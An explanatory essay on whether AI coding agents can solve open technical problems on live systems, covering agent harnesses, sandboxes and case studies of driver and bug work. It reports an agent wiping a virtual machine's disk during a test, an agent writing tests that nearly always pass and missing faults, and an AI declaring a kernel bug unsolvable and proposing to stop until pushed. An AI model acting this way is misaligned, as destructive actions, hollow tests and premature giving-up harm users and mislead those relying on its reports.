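# Can AI agents solve open technical problems by exploring a running computer system?

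## What the question means and how an agent works on a live system

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop. The model writes a command, a program executes it on a computer and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. The commands usually go to a shell, a text interface to the operating system. An agent with a shell can therefore do most of what an administrator does at a keyboard, such as reading logs, installing software, changing settings and restarting services.

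Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical agent, of a kind best known for coding, as able to help with anything a person can do from the command line, which includes work on the computer itself. An administrator can give an agent access to a live system, a running computer whose state the agent can inspect and change, and ask it to diagnose a fault or get a device working that nobody has written instructions for. Whether agents can solve open technical problems this way depends on three things that vary independently: how open the problem is, how much the agent does without a person, and whether the answer comes from exploring the machine.

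### Openness, autonomy and exploration

How open a problem is depends on who knows the answer when the agent starts. In an *unfamiliar* problem, someone knows the answer, usually the author of a test, but nobody gives it to the agent. For example, an agent might have to work out how to restore a file with an office's in-house backup command, which the staff already know how to use. Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks with known solutions, contains a task of this kind, in which the agent learns a custom encryption tool from its help text.

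An *undocumented* problem has no published answer, but the running system or device contains the information needed to work one out. For example, a keyboard may have colored lights that respond only to the manufacturer's Windows program. A Linux user can change one color at a time in that program, record the messages it sends over USB, and see which bytes differ. The manufacturer's engineers presumably know the message format, but they never released it.

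An *unsolved* problem is one whose answer nobody knows when the agent begins. For example, a laptop model might lose its wireless connection every few days, and its owners, its manufacturer and the maintainers of the driver (the software that lets the operating system control the wireless chip) might all have looked for the cause without finding it. The machine may not hold enough evidence to identify the cause, and there may be no fix short of replacing hardware.

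These grades are hard to verify. A problem is "undocumented" only if no answer appeared anywhere in the model's training text, and a web search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of that. The grades also go out of date. Once somebody posts a fix, the same fault may be unfamiliar to the next model, but it is no longer undocumented.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents' autonomy by the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes the five roles: an operator directs every action, a collaborator plans and acts jointly with the agent, a consultant offers expertise while the agent leads, an approver authorizes actions in specified risky situations, and an observer can only watch. The 2025 paper put the coding agents SWE-agent and Devin at the approver level. The scale describes how a product involves its user, which can differ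 from how much the user contributed to a solution. A user who approves forty commands without reading them has added almost nothing, but one suggestion to "try the older firmware" may have supplied the answer. It also matters who chose the problem, plugged in the hardware and judged the result.

*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, counts a piece of work as terminal work only if it meets three conditions: running commands is the main means of progress, the output shapes later actions, and removing the terminal would materially change what the agent does. The last condition is the most relevant to whether exploration helps an agent solve a problem, but the survey uses it to classify systems and does not measure anything by it. An agent might run fifty commands and then apply the fix it would have proposed after reading the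 first error message. Testing whether exploration helped requires running the same problems with the tools or the feedback removed and comparing the results.

### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A person types an instruction. The harness, the program around the model, combines it with other text into a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists files. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

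The machine returns mostly text, including printed results, error messages, log entries, and the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. The model then writes out its reasoning about this output, which may include a hypothesis about the fault. *ReAct* (2022), an early and influential paper on alternating reasoning with action, pointed out that such reasoning does not affect anything outside the model and so produces no new observation. A hypothesis therefore remains a guess until the agent runs a command to test it. A good next command would produce different output depending on which hypothesis is right. When the evidence favors one hypothesis, the agent makes a change, such as editing a configuration file or installing an older version of a package, and then checks whether the fault is gone.

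The loop stops when the model replies with a message and no tool request, whether or not the problem is solved. In one trial from Terminal-Bench's launch, an agent fitting curves to a light spectrum announced a sanity check on its results, then accepted negative amplitudes, which make no physical sense.

Some harnesses try to keep an agent from finishing with untested work or getting stuck in a loop. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found quite different policies. Hermes, an open-source agent, can reject a final answer if the model has changed code files without producing new evidence that they work. Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls in a row, while OpenCode stops after three to ask the user what to do. Pi's developers chose not to set a limit.

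The agent's own check is also distinct from the verifier, which is the test or person that decides whether the final state counts as a solution. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each Terminal-Bench task as an instruction, an isolated software environment, a set of automatic tests that serve as the verifier, and a reference solution. Because somebody has already solved each task, a benchmark built this way can measure how agents handle unfamiliar problems but cannot directly measure how they handle unsolved ones. The verifier for an unsolved problem has to work without a known answer. It could be a test that a device now responds, a test that a crash no longer occurs under the conditions that used to trigger it, or a specialist who examines the explanation.

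### What reaches the model

The model has no direct view of the computer. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the first prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may read and write, the current folder, the name of the shell, and the user's request. The model learns everything else about the machine from the output of tools. The prompt doesn't include a file that no command has opened, or anything that happened between two commands unless a log recorded it and a later command read that log. It usually won't include a blinking light, a loose cable or a stopped fan either, unless a sensor reports it or a person describes it.

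The model's context window also limits how much text the agent can use at once. Codex resends the whole history with every request, so the prompt keeps growing, and past a certain length the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that its own agent's summaries may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. During a long search for a fault, an odd line in the first log could disappear in the same way, and the agent would have to think to look for it again.

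All this is the work of the harness, which Barbaste and colleagues define as everything in an agent except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists its decisions in more detail: what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the state is kept, how observations return, when validation runs, how to recover from failures and when to stop. (Benchmark designers also use "harness" for the program that runs an agent through a set of tasks. That program wraps the agent from outside, while an agent's harness wraps the model.)

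It is unclear how much the harness contributes to an agent's results. Barbaste and colleagues point to mini-SWE-agent, whose harness has about 100 lines of code and a single tool. Its reported results on a standard test of software repair fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, but these figures are self-reported and come from different models at different dates. Bin and colleagues cite an 18-point gap between harnesses on a benchmark called WildClawBench. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI performance, publishes Terminal-Bench results for pairs of model and agent because the agent software can change the score. It is safer to read a claim that a model solved a problem on a live system as a claim about the pair.

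### Containers, virtual machines and physical computers

What an agent can find out also depends on the kind of machine the shell runs on. A container is an isolated software environment that shares the operating system's kernel with other containers, according to Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications*. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls memory, processes and hardware. An agent in a container can inspect and break the container's files, programs and settings, but it normally cannot load a driver or replace the kernel, so it has little scope to repair a kernel fault. Containers suit tests of applications. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop software, uses them because its tasks do not involve the operating system. Each of its containers starts in under 20 seconds, and about 15 can run at once on a server with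 16 GB of memory.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel and virtual hardware. In *Coding Agents in KVM*, Nagashima (2026) gives agents full administrator rights inside such a machine while the user keeps control of the real computer underneath. The agent can install another kernel, crash it and reboot. Nagashima gives it only simulated devices, because connecting physical ones would open paths to the real computer. A fault in a particular wireless chip would therefore not occur inside the virtual machine. An agent with administrator rights can also rewrite the logs kept there, so those logs are not a reliable record of what the agent did.

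A benchmark can reset a virtual machine quickly and with little extra storage if it saves only the changes from each trial. *MacAgentBench* (2026) keeps one 52 GB disk image of a Mac system and records each trial's changes in a separate layer of about 1 GB, which it discards after the trial. Startup time fell from about five minutes to under 30 seconds.

On a physical computer, the agent works with the real devices, including their timing and defects. This may be necessary for solving a driver problem or a hardware fault. The drawback is that, according to Nagashima, a damaged system has to be recovered from outside, typically by a person with a boot disk. Some damage, such as a bad firmware update, survives a fresh installation because it stays in the device.

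Resets matter because exploration includes trying things that may fail. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *DeltaBox* that commands which delete files or install packages leave effects on the disk, and that editing the conversation afterwards does not undo them. Returning to an earlier state means restoring running processes together with the files, because a program that is still running will hold in memory the contents of files that no longer exist. Their system does this in about 2 milliseconds. The usual method, saving a container and restarting it, takes between one and ten seconds and loses the running processes. The undo function in Anthropic's everyday coding agent covers only edits to files. No local reset can reverse a command that has changed a remote database.

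### An invented example: a service that will not start

The following case is invented. A small program called `gallery` serves family photographs from a Linux computer. After a routine software update, it no longer starts. The agent has a shell with administrator rights and an instruction to get the gallery running again and make sure it still runs after a restart.

| Step and command | Result | Remembered fact | Fact found only on this machine |
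|---|---|---|---|
| Status: `systemctl status gallery` | "failed", with an error code | This command reports on services | The program started and then quit |
| Log: `journalctl -u gallery -b` | "cannot read /home/gallery/photos.db: Permission denied" | Where Linux keeps service logs | Which file, and which error |
| Hypotheses: no command | None | A: the update changed the file's permissions. B: the update added a setting that hides home folders from the service | None yet |
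| Separating test: `sudo -u gallery head -c 6 /home/gallery/photos.db` | The first six characters of the file | The test must use the service's own account | The account can read the file, so A is wrong |
| Confirmation: `systemctl cat gallery` | The line `ProtectHome=yes` | What the setting does | The setting is present |
| Fix: an override file with `ProtectHome=tmpfs` and `BindPaths=/home/gallery`, then `systemctl daemon-reload` and `systemctl restart gallery` | The service starts | The syntax, and that an override outlasts the next update | Which folder the service needs |
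| Check: load the web page, reboot, load it again | The photographs appear both times | A service can run now and still fail at the next boot | The repair holds |

The log in the second row is the Linux journal. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) describes it as collecting events from the kernel, system services, login components and users' programs. The journal's error line fits both hypotheses. The separating test works because it reads the same file from the same account but outside the service, where the read would also fail if permissions were to blame. An agent that ran the test as administrator could not have told the hypotheses apart, because an administrator can read the file either way.

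The fix lets the service see its own folder and keeps the other home folders hidden. An agent that skipped the test and guessed B would have made the same repair a minute sooner. If A had been true, the same guess would have left the gallery broken, because the file's permissions would still have been wrong. It would also have added a new restriction on the service's access to home folders.

If the harness runs on the computer under repair, the reboot stops it too, and a person or another program has to start it again. A container would be a poor place for this exercise because most containers run a single application without a service manager, and restarting one does not restart the kernel.

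By the grades above, the problem is at most unfamiliar. The people who maintain the `gallery` package know about the new setting, and Linux administrators have met its side effects many times. Nearly every row relies on a remembered fact, and both hypotheses came from memory. The agent got the file name, the evidence against A and the confirmation of B from the machine. The problem would be undocumented if no manual explained the setting. The agent would then have to compare the service's configuration before and after the update, and reverse the differences one at a time to see which reversal brought the photographs back. That search would still draw on general knowledge of how to isolate a cause, but the answer would come from the machine.

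People tend to give one of three answers when asked whether agents can solve open technical problems on live systems. Some say agents already do, and have found faults and written working drivers where no published answer existed. Others say people still supply the decisive parts, because they choose the problem, give the hint that redirects the search, handle the hardware and judge whether the result is right. A third group says agents succeed mostly by recalling known fixes, and use commands to choose among them.

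## The case that agents already do it: drivers and faults with no published answer

Engineers who say that agents already solve such problems usually start by describing the work. As with the keyboard lights described earlier, the Windows driver of an undocumented device already sends it the right commands, so an owner who records them has the missing information, but in a form that is hard to read. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware*, Schaller (2026) writes that a developer normally captures the traffic, studies the raw bytes, guesses what each command does and checks every guess separately, which usually takes weeks. He says that none of this is "conceptually hard", but that it takes patience and skill. An agent "doesn't get bored", and it can go through thousands of lines of a recording, notice a sequence that repeats with one byte changed, propose a meaning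 for that byte and write a test for it.

The method is much older than agents. *Writing a driver for canoscan 3000*, an old message on the mailing list of SANE, the open-source project that supplies scanner drivers for Linux, advises a beginner to record the scanner's USB traffic under Windows and study how Windows controls it. People who tried this often ran out of patience. *Optrox driver for Linux* is the web page of someone whose scanner's manufacturer no longer existed. The owner made good recordings of the traffic and only had to decode them, but gave up, and the scanner went to a recycling room.

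Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, argues that agents have reduced the effort of getting a simple automation to work, and with it "the cost of trying and failing". Someone who would never have risked three weekends on getting an obscure scanner to work may risk an evening. Willison also quotes the developer of the image editor Paint.NET, who had Claude write a replacement for Direct2D, a Windows graphics component. The aim was to let the editor run under Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux. The developer says that without Claude this "would NEVER have happened", and admits that nobody has thoroughly reviewed most of the code.

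If this is right, a missing manual makes a problem slower to solve but not impossible, because the answer is in the machine and an agent can keep probing for it with little effort. Most of the evidence comes from four cases in 2026.

### A new driver for an old table

Microsoft's original Surface, released in 2008, was a tabletop computer with a projector and five infrared cameras under an acrylic screen. A finger on the screen reflects infrared light down to the cameras, which send their images to the computer through an expansion card codenamed Hydra. Microsoft released only a 32-bit driver for the card, written for Windows Vista, and never published the source code. Owners therefore had to stay on 32-bit Windows, with about 4 GB of memory and no way to upgrade to Windows 11.

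Schlarp (2026), in *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude*, describes how he used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to replace that driver over four weeknights. He is a security engineer with some experience of reverse engineering, which means working out how something functions from its behavior or compiled code. He had never worked on the Windows kernel or written Rust, the new driver's programming language, and he did not know the internals of PCI, the connection the card uses.

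Schlarp divided the work into a discovery phase and an implementation phase. During discovery, Claude examined the old driver's compiled code without running it and wrote a specification of the messages that pass between programs, driver and card. It did this in a container, with permission to run its tools unasked. Schlarp then wiped the conversation and had Claude criticize the specification afresh, and he repeated this until only trivia came up. One round caught a field that the specification described as a number of lines when it actually held the number of bytes in each line. The new driver was to rest on the specification alone, so that it would not copy Microsoft's code. (The separation was not strict, since Claude went back to the old driver's code at least once while debugging.)

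So far Claude had only read. To let it experiment, Schlarp put the card in a Linux computer with three virtual machines. One ran Windows 7 with the original driver, another ran 64-bit Windows 11 for the new driver, and the third ran a debugger that could inspect the Windows 11 kernel. Claude could switch the physical card between virtual machines and restart any that crashed. An agent confined to simulated devices, as in Nagashima's arrangement, could not have done this job, because it had to discover how the physical card behaved.

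Claude then turned the specification into a set of tests and ran them against the original driver. About 95 percent passed on the first run. The failures showed where the specification was wrong, and after corrections there were 227 tests. I would put more weight on this step than on the new driver, because it checked Claude's reading of the code against the old driver's actual behavior.

Claude planned the order of the implementation itself. It began with a driver that only loaded, wrote the functions that need no hardware, and then added support for the card piece by piece, running the tests at each stage. Schlarp left it running overnight, and after about five hours every test passed. The Windows 11 machine crashed 31 times during the implementation. Each crash required a restart, and that many would have frustrated a human developer.

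Data from the hardware corrected one of Claude's mistakes after reading more code had made it worse. The specification correctly stated that the card writes each row of pixels as 640 consecutive bytes, but while debugging, Claude became convinced that this was wrong. It went back to the old driver's code, found a more complicated conversion, implemented it and spent hours on the resulting faults. A raw dump of the data finally proved the specification right.

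The tests also passed despite faults, several of which Schlarp found. The camera images were garbled, and after Claude fixed that, they were flipped compared with the original driver's. Claude could have looked at the images but didn't think to. A later review by other instances of Claude found that 34 of the tests would almost always pass, because they recorded the driver's response without checking it. Schlarp also noticed that the cameras took much longer to start than under the old driver, and traced the delay to a warm-up routine Claude had added. Removing the routine revealed torn images. Claude's driver had been reading from the wrong one of two buffers, and the delay had hidden the error.

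In Schlarp's own tests, the finished driver works with all existing Surface software, and the table now runs Windows 11. The problem counts as undocumented here because no public description of the card or modern driver for it existed, although Microsoft's engineers had known how the card worked. The result is fairly well checked for a hobby project, since the new driver could be compared with the original and its code is public. However, nobody else has reported repeating the test, and few people own the table.

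### A scanner that took two attempts, and a laptop camera

Christian Schaller's scanner is in some ways the more informative case, because he failed before he succeeded. *Red Hat Engineering Director Uses AI to Tackle Linux's Undocumented Driver Problem* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes him as a long-time Linux kernel developer and a director of software engineering at Red Hat. But Schaller says he started with no background in any kind of driver development, least of all for scanners.

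*Using AI to create some hardware tools and bring back the past* (March 2026) describes an attempt to have Claude produce a Linux driver for a film scanner, which the writer called "a giant failure". He had bought the scanner, a Plustek OpticFilm 8200i, to digitize family negatives because Linux supported that model. But the manufacturer had since changed the chip inside without changing the name, and Linux did not support the new chip.

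Claude first analyzed the Windows and Mac drivers, without success. Schaller recorded USB traffic with Wireshark, but Claude judged the recordings too coarse. Schaller tried to turn a small development board into a relay that would capture the traffic, gave up and bought a hardware USB analyzer. He found documents for a chip called the GL845 and had Claude decompile the Windows driver into something closer to source code. He also bought a network-controlled power outlet so that Claude could switch the scanner off and on. After all this, the motor ran and the lamp lit, but no scan resembled the negative. Claude could not tell whether the motor was moving correctly and relied on Schaller, who didn't know either. Schaller resorted to building one tool to monitor the lamp with a camera and another to compare the scanner's noises with those of a working scan on a Mac.

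Schaller set the project aside for some months. Then he read a post by Tom Crider, a developer known as GloriousEggroll, who had fixed a mouse driver by giving an agent full control of a Windows system to capture the data it needed. Schaller pasted the post into Claude and asked for the same setup for his scanner. Within a few hours he had a recognizable scan. Some days later he had a nearly perfect driver, including infrared scanning, which helps remove dust and scratches from the picture.

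Schaller has since published a general version of the arrangement under the name hw-harness. It records the old driver, records the new one, and compares the two:

1. The manufacturer's Windows driver runs in a virtual machine that has control of the real device, and someone or something carries out an operation, such as a scan.
2. The Linux computer underneath records the USB traffic. Windows cannot detect the recording, because it happens outside the virtual machine.
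3. The new Linux driver carries out the same operation, and the same tool records it.
4. The agent compares the recordings. Each difference is a candidate for a bug in the new driver.

The comparison turns a vague question ("why is the picture black?") into a list of differences to test. If the Windows driver sends a certain message after switching on the lamp and the new driver doesn't, the agent can add the message and scan again. The agent can make progress without knowing how scanners work, which may be why the method helped somebody who didn't know either. Some differences may be harmless, such as a timestamp or a message whose order doesn't matter, and the agent has to find that out by trying. The recordings also cover only the operations that someone carried out under Windows, so the agent has nothing to compare for a setting that nobody used.

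The two attempts cannot show how much access to the machine contributed to the later success, because the tools and possibly the documents changed at the same time. Schaller gives most of the credit to the ability to run scans in Windows while capturing the traffic, and adds that improvements in Claude Code probably helped a great deal. He does not draw attention to a possible difference in the documents. Those he used in March describe the GL845, but in October he reports that the GL845 is in the older model and that his scanner has a GL128. The failed attempt apparently relied in part on the manual for the wrong chip.

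The problem also became less open between Schaller's giving up and his trying again, because someone else added support for the scanner to SANE. He discovered this only when his own driver was nearly finished. The problem was undocumented in March, but a published answer existed by the time of the successful attempt, so under strict grading it counts as unfamiliar. Nothing in Schaller's account suggests that Claude used the SANE code, and he describes a method in which every constant in the new driver comes from a recording. Still, an agent with web access could have found the code. The independent driver did give Schaller a useful check, since he could scan the same negative with both drivers and publish the results side by side.

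Schaller then told Claude to use the same arrangement on his laptop's built-in camera. Phoronix's *Claude Code / AI Shows Potential For Reverse-Engineering Hardware For Linux Support* reports that the laptop is a Lenovo ThinkPad X1 Carbon with a Sony sensor behind an Intel image processor, and that the camera produced dark images, among other faults. ilSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, also reports a marked color cast. This kind of camera has no USB traffic to record, so the harness has the agent read what Windows stores about the hardware, including driver installation files, the registry and the firmware tables that describe the computer's components. Schaller started the job in the morning and by evening had patches for the Linux kernel and for libcamera, the library that Linux programs use to operate such cameras. According to ilSoftware.it, the patches went to both projects for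 review.

This problem was undocumented, and Schaller claims only an improvement, not a full fix. His evidence is a set of before-and-after pictures taken in different lighting; he mentions that the room had become fairly dark by the end of the session. Páral (2026), in *Horizontal lines around moving objects on Thinkpad X1 Carbon Gen14 camera*, reported a different image fault with the camera on the same model in July, and the report was still open at the end of August.

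### A printer that already worked elsewhere

The HP Laser 1008a is an inexpensive printer from 2023. TechRadar's *No driver, no problem* reports that official drivers existed for Windows and Linux, and that Kuber Mehta, a developer in India, used Claude Code to produce one for macOS through a series of careful prompts. Mehta's evidence that it works is that he can print from any program with the usual keyboard shortcut, as he describes in Tom's Hardware's *Dev uses Claude AI to create native macOS driver*. He has released the software.

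The version that Tom's Hardware covered was not fully "native", because it depended on a Linux container to drive the printer. In *Where Can I get Mac OS 15.2.3 driver for Laserjet printer 1008a?* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, the top-ranked reply suggests connecting the printer to a small Linux computer and sharing it with the Mac over the network. Putting the Linux system inside the Mac is neater, and making the parts work together took effort, but the idea had already been published, so I would grade this version unfamiliar.

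*Teen Developer Uses Claude Code to Build Native macOS Driver*, an unsigned summary on a small site, describes a later version that uses neither the container nor HP's own components. It relies on a modified copy of SpliX, an open-source printing engine, and the Mac's own USB software, and the whole project reportedly took four hours. If that is accurate, the later version comes closer to an undocumented problem, since someone had to work out how to change SpliX for this printer. But the source is too weak to support a firm conclusion. Mehta's case is better evidence that agents can assemble known parts for a device nobody else cared about, which is probably what most owners of such devices want.

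### A stall that QEMU's own developers had missed

In the last case, the answer was checked the most independently, but we know the least about who found it. Jens Axboe, who maintains the part of the Linux kernel that handles disks, had a virtual machine whose simulated SATA disk was inexplicably slow. The machine ran in QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines. On 13 February 2026, he posted that he had spent "some quality time with claude" on the problem and that it "took a while". He sent the QEMU developers a fix the same day.

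Axboe (2026), in *[PATCH 1/2] fdmon-io_uring*, explains the cause. When a program in the virtual machine reads from the simulated disk, one thread of QEMU places the request in a queue, and another thread, the main loop, passes the queue to the real computer's kernel. With this type of disk, the first thread did not wake the main loop after adding a request, so the request could wait for up to 499 milliseconds while the main loop slept.

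His test reads 128 MB in batches of 16 requests, with short pauses that imitate a program working on the data. It took 25.76 seconds on the simulated SATA disk and about 1.25 seconds on two other types of simulated disk. When he ran the slow test again while keeping the remote connection to the virtual machine busy, it took 1.23 seconds. Unrelated network activity would not have sped up a disk that was slow in itself, but it could have woken a sleeping main loop. The length of the delay also fits this explanation closely, since the test sends 64 batches and the additional 24.5 seconds come to about 0.38 seconds per batch, within the longest sleep that Axboe gives.

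The fix adds one instruction that wakes the main loop whenever a request joins the queue. With it, the test took 1.30 seconds. Kevin Wolf, a QEMU developer, wrote that the project had completely missed this path in its recent changes. Fiona Ebner confirmed that the patch also fixed a problem she had reported, and she suggested a cleaner place for the instruction. Stefan Hajnoczi, one of the maintainers, agreed, and Axboe sent a revised version, *[PATCH v2] aio-posix* (2026).

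This was an unsolved problem by the definition used here, though a small and recent one. At least one other person knew of the symptom, but as far as the exchange shows, nobody knew the cause, and the people who knew the code best accepted the explanation as soon as they read it. Axboe is among the people best equipped to find such a fault, and he does not say whether he or Claude thought of the busy connection, or which of them first suspected the main loop. An expert and an agent together found a cause that specialists had overlooked, but it would be a stretch to credit the agent with more than a share.

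It also shows a limit to the claim that a failed probe does little harm. To check whether the slowness affected another type of disk, Claude ran a test program that wiped the virtual machine's disk `/dev/vda`. It concluded that this type of disk was fine. When Axboe confronted it, it answered, "Yes, I did do that". The loss was minor because the virtual machine could be rebuilt, but the same mistake could be serious on a machine that can't be.

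### Successes without a count of failures

All these reports come, directly or secondhand, from people who did the work and wrote about it because it succeeded. Nobody recorded how many others tried something similar and failed. In an invented example, 1,000 people set an agent to work on an undocumented device and 100 succeed. If half of those who succeed and 2 percent of those who fail write about it, readers will find 50 success stories and 18 accounts of failure. Nearly three-quarters of the accounts will describe success, even though the method fails 90 percent of the time.

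Cheaper attempts make this worse. If an attempt costs a tenth of what it used to and people make ten times as many, there will be ten times as many successes even if the chance of success per attempt hasn't changed. A growing number of stories could therefore mean that agents have improved or that more people are trying. Willison's point about cost is a good reason for an individual to try, since a rare success may be worth many wasted evenings, but it is little evidence of how rare the successes are.

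Schaller is unusual in having published a failure. His scanner would have counted as a failure in the summer of 2026 and as a success by October. In the same March post, he reports that the agents he had tried, from three companies, more often than not went in circles, drifted off course or took shortcuts when he left them alone. He also reports that Claude kept failing for months to update an old music player, XMMS, until Opus 4.6 did it in a couple of hours with no help after the first instruction. That job involved rewriting known code rather than finding something out from a device, but it suggests that some failures are specific to one model and disappear with the next. A failure rate measured on an older model may therefore be too pessimistic by the time anyone reads it.

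Related work on code review provides a rare result that counts failures as well as successes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, asked an AI tool to find problems in code and received 60, each with a fix. In PC Gamer's *Major Linux kernel dev says we 'can't ignore' AI*, he estimates that two-thirds of the fixes were right and that the wrong ones still pointed to a fairly real problem. The tool was reviewing code, so the figure doesn't apply to agents that probe a running system. But it shows that readers learn much more from a full set of results, including the errors, than from only the best ones.

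Defenders of the affirmative view can reply that the dispute is about whether agents can do such things, so a single verified case settles it, however many failures surround it. I think this is correct, and that the cases meet the standard. Schlarp's driver refutes the claim that an agent cannot write a working driver for undocumented hardware. He built the laboratory and caught some serious faults, but Claude wrote the specification, the tests and the driver, and it wrote most of the driver while he slept. Axboe's patch refutes the narrower claim that an agent cannot help with a fault whose cause nobody knows.

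Four successes out of an unknown number of attempts don't show how likely an agent is to produce a driver for another unsupported scanner in an evening. They are compatible with almost any success rate above zero. In all four cases, the agent also had something that worked to compare with the part that didn't, or to borrow from: the table's original driver, the scanner's Windows software, the printer's Linux support, and QEMU's faster disks. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about problems that lack such a reference. The laptop with the unreliable wireless connection would be one if it failed under every operating system and every version of the driver. A working reference is also not enough by itself. Schaller had one in March, on his Mac, and still got no picture.

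## The case that people still supply the decisive parts

A person worked alongside the agent in each of these four cases. Schlarp built a laboratory and spotted the flipped camera images, Schaller kept buying equipment, Axboe knew the kernel's disk code better than almost anyone, and Mehta guided the work on his printer driver with a series of corrections. People who hold the second view accept that the agents did most of the typing, but say this is the wrong measure because a few human judgments decided whether the typing produced anything useful.

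On this view, someone has to choose a problem that the available evidence can settle, keep the work going when the agent proposes to stop, catch a false conclusion before the agent builds on it, and decide whether the result is right. Each judgment is brief, but a mistake in any of them can waste the rest of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each of the four right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right in about 41 percent of attempts (0.8⁴). An expert who is right 95 percent of the time gets all four right in about 81 percent, so a few minutes of the expert's thought doubles the success rate, even though the agent does hours of work.

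A contribution is decisive here if the attempt would have failed without it. Both the person's and the agent's contributions can be decisive, so showing that the agent was indispensable doesn't refute the view that people still supply decisive parts. It would be refuted if an agent made the same judgments equally well without a person involved, perhaps with help from a simple program around it.

### The black screen on Torvalds's computer

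Linus Torvalds created Linux and still decides what goes into its kernel. He now mostly reviews other people's code, but in August 2026 he fixed a fault on his own computer, which had a 16 GB Intel Battlemage graphics card. When he started the computer from cold, the screen stayed black. The compositor, the program that draws the desktop, kept failing, and GDM, the program that shows the login screen, kept restarting it.

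The cause lay in Xe, the Linux driver for recent Intel graphics. The card reserves an area of its memory for its compression hardware, which keeps records there of how it has compressed the rest. The driver looks up where this area begins and passes everything below that point to its memory allocator, the code that hands out free memory. According to the commit message, the explanation that accompanies a change to the kernel's code, the driver got the boundary slightly wrong. The failure then unfolded as follows, with addresses in hexadecimal:

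1. The reserved area began at address 0x3fafff800, about 15.9 GB into the card's memory.
2. The driver rounded this address up to the next multiple of 128 KB, which was 0x3fb000000. The rounded address was 2 KB too high.
3. The allocator treated everything below the rounded address as free. It hands out memory in pages of 4 KB, and the second half of the last page belonged to the compression hardware.
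4. On each cold start, the driver put a page table in that last page. A page table tells the card where in its memory to find the data that a program refers to. This one served Mesa, the software through which Linux programs use the card.
5. The compression hardware wrote its own records over the second half of the page. This erased the entry for the memory in which the compositor kept its commands to the card.
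6. The compositor sent its first commands, the card could not find them, and the compositor failed. GDM restarted it, with the same result.

A limit that marks the end of usable memory has to be rounded down, because rounding up would include memory that something else is using. Torvalds's fix rounds down to the nearest 4 KB page, which leaves one of his card's roughly four million pages unused.

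Several things made such a small mistake hard to find. The compression hardware writes its records without a command from any program, and before ordinary programs have started, so there was no faulty command to trace. Linux Stans' *Linus Torvalds Uses AI to Crack a Nasty GPU Bug* adds that restarting GDM by hand seemed to cure the problem, because the next page table happened to land elsewhere. The driver had a check for a misplaced boundary, but most users' kernels left it out, and it tested the address only after the rounding, when the address always looked correct.

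The mistake had been in the kernel for nearly two years. Torvalds suspects that an update to another program changed where the page tables were placed, which made the fault appear regularly, but IlSoftware.it's *Linus Torvalds scova un bug Intel con l'AI e dà una lezione* notes that he isn't certain. The best evidence for the explanation was the content of the damaged page. Linux Stans reports that it was full of values such as 0xcccc000000000000 in a regular pattern, which matches compression records and nothing that a program would normally write.

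### Who did what

The commit message is the best source on the division of labor. The AI wrote the technical explanation, and Torvalds added a closing note, which Willison (2026) quotes. Torvalds credits the AI with "much of the grunt-work", meaning that it added debugging code and analyzed its output. But he says it also "several times stated flat out that this was impossible and unsolvable" and suggested writing a report instead. It went back to work when he pushed. Linuxiac, a Linux news site, reports that the search took 24 patches, each adding more debugging code, and 18 boots of the computer.

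Press accounts credit Torvalds with more than this. IlSoftware.it says he decided which data to collect, recognized dead ends and judged when the evidence was strong enough to change the driver. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* argues that somebody without his knowledge would have let the AI call the bug unfixable and give up. Both may well be right, but in his note Torvalds claims only to have been stubborn. He doesn't say whether he or the AI first suspected the rounding, or how he pushed it to continue. This matters because anyone could have told the AI to "keep going", but it takes years of experience to give an instruction like "print the contents of that page table before the compositor starts".

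Torvalds also did things that nobody would think to record. He saw that the screen was black, decided that the problem was worth investigating, and put his name to the change. The fix went into the kernel and is due to reach older versions too, so other people now depend on his judgment in approving it.

It's FOSS says that outsiders don't know which model or tool Torvalds used. We therefore can't tell whether a stronger model available at the time would also have given up. The site also guesses that Torvalds would have found the bug alone with a little more time, which would make the AI a convenience, but his own phrase, "enormously helped", suggests that he valued the help more highly.

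### What an unattended run would have returned

An unattended agent would probably have returned a report, because the loop would have ended the first time it output "this is unsolvable" without a tool request.

If the AI had already narrowed the failure to a missing entry in a page table, an Intel engineer who knew the card's memory layout might have recognized the cause from the report. But a report only helps if someone with the right knowledge has time to read it. Earlier in 2026, Torvalds complained that people using the same AI tools were flooding the kernel's security mailing list with duplicate reports, as Kundu describes in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*. As far as anyone knew, nobody had already reported his black screen, but a report on it would have competed for the same maintainers' attention.

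A false repair would have been worse. Because restarting GDM by hand brought up the desktop, an agent told to get rid of the black screen could have made GDM restart automatically after every cold start. That change would have passed a test that only checked for a working desktop. The driver would still have been handing out the bad page, which might next have held part of another program's data. One commenter on Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026) describes a real patch of this kind, which arrived with an AI-written bug report. The patch ignored all errors, and it seemed to work for the sender only because the step it skipped was unnecessary on that machine. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the mistake is easy to make because a symptom is much easier to test for than a cause.

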